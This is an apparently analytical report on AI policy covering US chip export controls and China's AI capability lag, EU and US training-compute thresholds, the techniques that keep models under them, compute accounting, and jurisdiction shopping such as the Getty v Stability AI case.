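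The two estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3 come from a pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index is short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which K3 is good at. Epoch AI's index covers a wider range and accounts for how hard each test is, though K3's score on it was still preliminary.

The British figures, which Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*, come from 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in this field has narrowed. The gap was still wide on harder tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed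 28.5.

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites 2.7 per cent from Stanford's annual AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) takes its June figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. These percentages are differences between test scores, which shrink when a test becomes too easy. V4 and GPT-5.5 were three points apart in the mathematics contest, yet on CAISI's overall scale GPT-5.5 has about twelve times V4's odds of solving a given task.

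All these comparisons use released models, but American developers also have stronger unreleased ones. Anthropic's employees had a version of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview nine to eleven months after that announcement.

The trend shows no sign that the controls have lengthened the lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, and most of the 2026 estimates are at or below that average. A sixfold disadvantage in computing power has therefore coincided with a fairly short delay in ability.

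One reason is that a country needs most of its chips to run experiments and serve customers, not to train its best model, so a shortage may affect those uses first. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. Low Chinese prices probably also explain part of that gap.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its expected output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar figure using assumptions generous to Huawei. It put Huawei's computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per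 cent in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster.

Even so, 880,000 H100-equivalents in one year is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. That amount matters a good deal to China, though it is small compared with Nvidia's output.

Much of it also depends on foreign parts. Huawei's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips that each source of memory could support in 2026:

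| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

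The controls on chipmaking equipment also hold Huawei back. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and China cannot buy them. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, so it is much harder to smuggle than a server. Because of the controls on these machines, China can't easily replace the American chips it fails to get, which makes the leaks in the chip controls less serious.

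*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum Group, is more optimistic about China's memory industry and describes the gap as "one cycle, not one decade". That is compatible with Epoch AI's figures, since a company can be one generation behind in quality and still produce very little. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is aiming for more than 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

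Huawei has faced less competition in China than it normally would. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He was referring to legal sales, and Chinese developers were still seeking Nvidia chips by other routes. One reason they prefer Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, is that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

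### Learning from American models

A developer can also save on chips by distilling a stronger model. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

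Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each account suits the side it comes from, because if distillation explains the catching up, the chip controls look better and Chinese engineers look worse.

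The public evidence doesn't settle how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. Scaling01 found that the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain that, but so could following being easier than leading, or a habit of training for well-known tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may partly explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because American models often refuse to write attacks and so provide few examples to copy, but Moonshot may also just have cared more about coding.

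In a sense, distillation is another form of remote access, because the American company's chips compute the answers. But it only helps with training, so Moonshot still needs chips, its own or somebody else's, to answer its users' questions.

### What American companies lost

Nvidia bore the clearest cost. When the government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and components it could no longer use. It also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the time sales stopped, according to Epoch AI. AMD, whose chip for China fell under the same restriction, took a charge of about $800 million.

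Nvidia had built the written-off H20s for the Chinese market, so they were a real waste. Losing future sales to China costs it less if other customers want the chips. CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026, so Nvidia can sell to American cloud companies much of what it might have sold to China. Its total revenue rose by 65 per cent, to $216 billion, in the financial year when it lost the H20 business. If the shortage ends, each lost Chinese customer will cost it more.

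Companies without a queue of other buyers fare worse. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, compared American suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS put on its Entity List with other American firms, before and after each listing. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what the market would have predicted, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. Those two figures imply about 150 affected suppliers.

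The suppliers also became less profitable and employed fewer people. They tended to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not targeted, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the lost business with customers elsewhere. Most of the listings predate the AI chip controls and cover many other technologies, so the $130 billion is not the cost of those controls. The findings do show that American suppliers can lose more business than a rule requires.

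### What compliance costs everyone else

Companies that want to obey the rules need specialists to interpret them, and some make mistakes. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a $252 million penalty for Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. Its compliance staff had used the wrong legal test to decide whether machines assembled in South Korea needed an American licence. The German company Bosch paid about $36 million over sales to Huawei, and BIS said Bosch's export-control team had been too small to keep up with a 2020 change in the rules. Licence applications also took longer on average in 2025 and early 2026.

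Buyers in South-East Asia have had less chance to prepare. Nanos and colleagues report that after the November 2026 rule, Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The losses of operators in the region don't appear in any American company's accounts.

Some of the harm comes from Washington's reversals rather than from the controls themselves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these reversals have made it hard for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. A strict rule that stayed the same for five years might harm them less than a mild one that changed every six months.

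### Do the controls work, and would enforcement help?

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the controls are working despite the leaks. The best evidence for his view is Huawei's small and shrinking share of world output. On this view, China's shortage should get worse as demand for AI grows, even if some smuggling continues.

Anthropic and many of the politicians and analysts who favour a hard line on China put more weight on enforcement. Rhodium Group describes their position as follows: AI is starting to speed up AI research, so the United States has a limited time in which its lead in computing power counts most, and leaks during that time would be damaging. FDD, which criticised BIS over sales to Chinese subsidiaries, also wants stricter enforcement. If they are right, China's lag should grow noticeably once the government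 closes the remaining gaps. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

Jensen Huang believes that tighter controls mainly push China to build its own chips, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American ones. If he is right, Huawei should grow faster when Washington tightens the rules and more slowly when it relaxes them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, disputes that relaxing the rules would slow Huawei, because it expects Beijing to reserve customers for Chinese chipmakers whatever the United States sells. China's restrictions on H20 imports in 2025 support IFP's view.

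Rhodium Group's scenarios help show how much the difference between these views matters. The group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030, under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production.

| American policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
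| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in both columns. If Huang is right that strict enforcement is what makes Chinese production grow quickly, the choice is between the top left and the bottom right, and the American lead in 2030 is five to one either way. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a much bigger lead before then, at twelve to one in 2027. So someone who expects the next two years to decide the contest could accept Huang's argument and still want the controls tightened.

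Chatham House objects instead that computing power matters less than all of these people assume, because better algorithms and training methods let developers do more with the chips they have. The short lag in 2026 fits this, though American developers can use better algorithms too, and they have more chips to run them on.

### No world without controls

Any estimate of what the controls achieved depends heavily on how much computing power one assumes China would have had without them, which nobody can observe. China now has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If it would otherwise have had 12 per cent, the controls did very little, but if it would have had 25 per cent, they cut its share by more than half.

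Nvidia's accounts are not a reliable way to choose between these numbers. China, including Hong Kong, provided 26 per cent of the company's revenue in the year to January 2022, the last full year before the controls, and 13 per cent three years later. Yet over the same period Nvidia's Chinese sales more than doubled, from about $7 billion to $17 billion. The share fell because American companies began buying far more chips, which they might have done without the controls. Both measures also include graphics cards for video games.

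Unlike in the carbon-market studies, economists have no similar unregulated case for comparison, and the rules have changed so often that no version lasted long enough to show its full effect. Chinese companies also prepared in advance. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory kept its production up long after the restrictions began, so the restrictions looked weaker in 2025 than they may look in 2027.

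The effect of the November 2026 rule will be hard to isolate, even though it closes a large gap in the controls on a known date. American developers are also trying to stop distillation, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the cause could be the rule, those efforts, or both.

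## Training-compute thresholds and the ways to stay under them

The chip controls limit how much computation a developer can buy. Other laws set no such limit, but if the computation used to train a model passes a threshold, the developer may have to test the model for dangerous abilities or report to the government. Developers of models below the threshold have lighter duties or none. These thresholds are becoming less reliable because developers keep finding ways to make models more capable without a matching rise in the operations that the laws count.

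### Why laws count operations

Legislators would rather regulate models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that before a model exists. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and it is a rough substitute because of scaling laws, the regular pattern in which models trained with more computation make fewer prediction errors. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that cloud providers can help verify the figure without seeing trade secrets. Training compute also rises with spending, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

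Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. They advise against using thresholds to track a particular level of ability, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach it.

### The European and American thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as posing a systemic risk, meaning that it could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

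Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

American rules have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models above that threshold, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, used the same threshold to control exports of model weights. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ and is in force, though its heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

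The instruments differ in how they treat training that happens after the main run:

| Instrument | Threshold | Status | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Counts fine-tuning and synthetic data |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked | Unclear |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 | Counted large fine-tuning runs, but only on models already above the threshold |
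| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |

In the EU, a model's training-compute total can keep growing after release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it, the model crosses the threshold and the company has to notify the Commission. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

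### Estimating the total

A common estimate of training compute needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word-parts in its training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

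Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on almost as much data, 14.8 trillion tokens, and V3 is larger, with 671 billion parameters. But DeepSeek divided most of those parameters into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, so the calculation uses that number:

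6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3's training compute was therefore a third of the threshold. If every parameter had been used for every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10²⁵, or 18 times as much.

The low figure is accurate, since DeepSeek did perform fewer operations, but it is a poor guide to what V3 can do. A model with many experts can store a great deal of knowledge and use only the relevant part each time. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B on a broad test of knowledge and beat it on difficult science questions, yet the threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B and not V3.

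Officials can check such an estimate against the hardware. V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would give about 10²⁵ operations at the chips' full 16-bit speed. The estimate implies that the chips ran at about a third of that speed, which is plausible. If it had implied 3 per cent, officials would have reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

### Fine-tuning and reasoning training

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that could keep a highly capable model below a threshold. The most familiar is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen data. This typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training, and mostly adapts abilities the model already has. But a developer could also end the main run early, continue training on general data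 and call the second stage fine-tuning. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether that stage counted towards the threshold. It probably does count in the EU, because the AI Act's threshold is cumulative.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute, because there is far too much fine-tuning to count all of it. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

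This figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in the error is about 1 per cent, so they treat a 2 per cent fall as the smallest reliable improvement. The compute needed for that is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount, an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up.

The weakness of the 15 per cent rule is that it depends on average error, and a model can get much better at particular tasks with a smaller increase in compute. Epoch AI's example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably GPT-4o with added reasoning training, a kind of fine-tuning. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics, though some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than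 10 per cent of GPT-4o's original compute, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure. If that is right, a 15 per cent rule would not have covered one of the largest recent jumps in ability.

The European Commission's rule for companies that modify somebody else's model is looser still. They take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU threshold for a new model. A company could therefore give an existing model strong reasoning abilities without taking on a developer's duties. The Commission set the figure high so that most businesses could adapt models without taking on those duties.

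### Distillation and the unreleased teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar methods of reusing models can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten.

Their evidence for such a large saving is mixed. Some of it concerns students that are smaller than their teachers but not necessarily as good. DistilBERT, an early language model, had 40 per cent fewer parameters than its teacher but kept only 97 per cent of its ability. Other evidence comes from agents that learned by trial and error with a trained agent's help. One of these needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In the comparison closest to the legal question, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

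A developer could also train a teacher far above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only a student that falls below. Pistillo and Villalobos call this teacher "incognito". Meta's Llama 4 family, announced in April 2025, had a similar structure, though Meta was open about it. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and used a much larger one called Behemoth, which it did not release with them, as a teacher. Meta gave enough information to apply the formula to all three:

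| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | At least 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

Both released models are below 10²⁵, while the teacher is at five times that. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so this doesn't suggest that Meta was avoiding the AI Act. But a regulator who looked only at the students' own training would miss most of the computation behind them.

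Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. Regulators could cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the developer releases the teacher. Or they could use a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10²⁴ in the EU. The lower threshold would be easier to apply when the teacher's training compute is unknown. But if distillation usually cuts training compute by a factor closer to 2.5 than to 10, it would also catch many students that are well behind the frontier.

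The Commission's later guidelines may already cover a developer's own student models. They mention distillation as a reason for defining "model" broadly, and they count later development by the same company as part of the same model. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, similarly concludes that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is still a general-purpose model. Llama 4 would still be a hard case, because Meta trained Maverick alongside Behemoth rather than after it.

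The guidelines help less when the teacher model belongs to another company, as in the American accusations against Chinese developers. A developer that buys answers from a rival's model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it, and has no reason to find out.

### Model expansion

Developers can also train a small model, add parameters to it and continue training. The enlarged model learns faster than one trained from scratch because it keeps what the small model learned. Pistillo and Villalobos found compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent in the research on this technique.

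In the EU, splitting training into two stages that are each below 10²⁵ doesn't help a developer avoid the threshold, because the cumulative count would probably include both. But an expanded model can be as good as an ordinary model above the threshold while its total compute stays below it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose halving the threshold for expanded models, to 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU, or lowering it to 2 × 10²⁴ to allow for the largest reductions in compute.

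The largest saving, 76 per cent, came from an image classifier. The same method saved 39 per cent on BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is more than 3,000 times larger, so the savings may not carry over to a model of that size. A fivefold cut in a legal threshold would be hard to justify on this evidence.

### More computation for each answer

The fourth technique is to use more computation when running a finished model, which needs no extra training. A developer can have the model write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request than the efficient amount can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold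 increase.

On these figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. To achieve this, the developer would raise the computation used per request from about 10¹¹ operations, the efficient amount for such a model, to 10¹⁴. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the excess into an equivalent amount of training computation and adding it to the model's training total.

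The conversion depends heavily on the task. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can tell which one succeeded, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. They help much less with an essay or a business plan. The developer also doesn't always decide how much computation goes into an answer. Customers who download a model's weights can run the model as many times as they can afford, long after the developer has stopped counting computation.

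Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that this technique will be a common workaround, because it makes every answer more expensive. Their reasoning is reassuring for a chatbot with millions of users, but less so for a few demanding tasks, such as finding a serious flaw in widely used software, for which somebody might pay a thousand times the normal price.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code attach no obligations to this run-time computation.

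| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No general estimate | Count it above 15% of the original training |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to 10 times | Cover students of large teachers, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Model expansion | 20–76% | Lower the threshold by half or more |
| More computation per answer | About 100 times; more in maths and coding | Convert the excess into training compute |

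Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of these numbers come from experiments designed for other purposes. A regulator also can't multiply the savings together, because nobody has shown that a distilled model gains as much from extra reasoning as an ordinary one. The table is therefore better evidence that the gaps exist than of how far to move a threshold.

### What belongs in the count

Even a developer that wants to report its compute honestly has to decide what to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists several kinds of work that a narrow count might leave out. Developers train teacher models and prepare data before the main run. They often train several versions of a model and keep only the best. Their chips also perform many multiplications by zero, which don't affect the result.

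An invented project shows how much these choices can matter:

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning and reasoning training | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Versions that the developer abandoned | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |

If the developer counts only the first two items, the total is 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Including the generation of synthetic data, as the AI Act does, brings it to 9 × 10²⁴. Including the abandoned versions as well brings it to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold, even though the developer has done the same amount of computation in all three cases.

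Casper and colleagues would count the compute used for the abandoned versions but not for the refusal training, so that developers have no reason to skimp on safety to stay below a threshold. Because most work that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, this exemption is open to abuse. They would therefore require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that officials can audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out abandoned versions. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

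They would also exempt models and data that a developer gets free from others, because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace. Regulators could still count the compute behind anything the developer itself had published in about the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. Companies that formally work together would count as one developer.

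They also suggest separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would bring a model under the rules. Data written by people is expensive but needs no computation, while data written by machines is cheap but needs a lot, so a developer can reduce one total by increasing the other. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if it passed both thresholds. As with the 2022 chip rule, which also had two conditions, a company could have escaped by lowering whichever figure was easier to change.

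Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, raises a problem that better accounting can't solve. A simple total of training compute gives every operation the same weight, although an operation spent on reasoning training can add much more ability than one spent on pre-training. This hardly mattered when pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. By 2025, however, reasoning-training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Google DeepMind has an interest in the argument because it develops models that these thresholds cover, but the technical points are sound.

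The usual totals also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the compute used when models build practice tasks for training other models. Tools such as web search and coding software make the finished product more capable without adding to training compute. Regulators could weight each activity separately, but Epoch AI argues that nobody understands well enough how these activities contribute to a model's abilities, or how they interact.

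### Has anyone stayed below a threshold on purpose?

No one appears to have documented a developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to avoid a rule. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could do this but name no company that has.

The closest to a real example in Casper and colleagues' paper is DeepSeek's claim that V3 cost less than $6 million to train. They call the figure misleadingly low because V3 learned partly from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the figure excludes R1's training. They were criticizing a cost estimate, and no legal threshold was involved. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related model, took one-fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. If R1 took a similar amount, including it would raise V3's total only to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well under the EU threshold.

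Developers pay for computation, so commercial motives can explain everything they have done so far. The result is technical drift, in which the threshold becomes less accurate even though nobody is trying to defeat it.

Drift and deliberate gaming need different remedies. A legislature could punish companies that split up or relabel their training to escape a rule, but that would do nothing about a company that had found a more efficient method. To deal with drift, regulators have to change the threshold or what they count towards it. The two are also hard to tell apart from outside, because a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations looks the same whether its developer ran out of money or chose to stay under the threshold. To distinguish them, an investigator would need internal messages, or records of a training run that stopped early for no technical reason.

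The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so before then developers had less reason to deliberately stay below 10²⁵.

### When the threshold catches too many models

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, models that are nowhere near the frontier begin to cross it. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would take about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $3 an hour, that is about $21 million, which is within reach of many companies that are not frontier developers.

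Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, and none known to be above 10²⁶. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10²⁵, which already exceeds the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues think a threshold should select. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

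The problem arises because the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises every year, while its training-compute threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B is still above the threshold in December 2026, although it is far behind the best models by then.

A developer in this position can ask the Commission to accept that its model is no longer, or never was, among the most advanced. The developer has to supply evidence, such as test results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safety measures make the model harmless, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. If the Commission agrees to the request, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

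This procedure makes the threshold less rigid, but each case takes work on both sides, so it suits a few unusual models better than dozens of ordinary ones. Alternatively, the Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu).

Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Their motive is partly commercial, but experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, also supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, the Commission still hadn't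 committed to a change, and Ansari's survey of September 2026 lists 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would exempt Llama 3.1 405B, which few people would mind, but it would also let efficient developers build more capable models without crossing the threshold. If distillation saves 60 per cent of training compute, a developer can now stay under the threshold and match a model trained conventionally with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the higher threshold, it could match one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶.

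Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold to 10²⁴ for some models, while France and Germany want to raise it for all models. Both sides could be right, because a single threshold can cover too many inefficient models and too few efficient ones at the same time, and no one number would fix both problems.

A threshold that moved with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run, would stop the list from growing indefinitely. It would also make developers' legal position harder to predict, because a rival's next model could change it. It would still miss a model like V3 that gets unusual ability from little computation.

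### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds want officials to use a count of operations to choose which models to examine first. They don't claim that the count can measure danger. Epoch AI criticizes thresholds but accepts this use, because developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins and an auditor can check the amount afterwards. It also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on computation. Ansari also considers thresholds a useful first screen, but thinks they are insufficient without rules for how people use the finished model.

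The Commission already considers more than training compute for the Act's lower tier of duties. Its guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings basic duties such as documentation. But they give the example of a speech-transcription model trained with ten times that amount, which isn't general-purpose because it can do only one thing. A model below 10²³ can also qualify if it is versatile enough.

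The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, and training compute measures neither. On paper, this power covers V3, Maverick and any other model that is more capable than its training compute suggests.

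Designation is slower than the threshold, though. A developer that expects to cross 10²⁵ may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. A developer below the line has no such duty, so officials have to find out about the model some other way, perhaps only after its release. That developer's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. If it has already published the weights, nobody can recall the copies people have made.

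It is not confirmed that the Commission has ever used this power. Its FAQ explains how designation works but names no designated model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so any designation should eventually appear on that list.

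## Choosing where to train, incorporate and release

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and choose a different location, which people call jurisdiction shopping. The term covers training a model in another country, moving the company's legal seat or head office, keeping a product out of a strict market, and publishing a model's weights from abroad for anyone to download. Whether one of these moves works depends on what makes the law apply. A developer can avoid a law that applies where photographs are copied by copying them elsewhere, but avoiding a law that applies where customers use the product means giving up those customers.

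| Move | Law it may escape | Law it doesn't escape | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train elsewhere | Applies where the copying happens | Applies where people use the model | Stable Diffusion |
| Move the head office | Applies to companies based in a country | Applies to sales, or to technology developed there | Manus |
| Withhold a product | Applies to products on the market | Applies to data the company has already used | Llama |
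| Publish weights abroad | Depends on punishing the publisher | Applies to local businesses that use the model | Stable Diffusion, DeepSeek |

### Training in another country

The best-documented case, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), concerns copyright and the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the model. Stability is an English company, but it said the training took place on Amazon's machines outside the United Kingdom. Getty dropped the claim late in the June 2025 trial, accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK.

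Stability's incorporation in England didn't save that claim, because the law applied according to where the copying happened. But the case doesn't show that Stability trained abroad to avoid British law. The model grew out of research at German universities, and Stability gave the researchers access to computing power it was already renting from Amazon. The judge made no finding about where the training happened, because by then the case didn't require one.

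British law has a safeguard against copying done abroad: importing an article can infringe copyright if making it in the UK would have done so. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, could be an "infringing copy", but held that it must contain a copy of the work at some point. Both sides agreed that the model's weights do not store Getty's pictures, so the claim failed. The judge's reading allows what Getty's lawyer had warned about, which is that people could do the infringing acts abroad and import the result, if the result is a model like this one.

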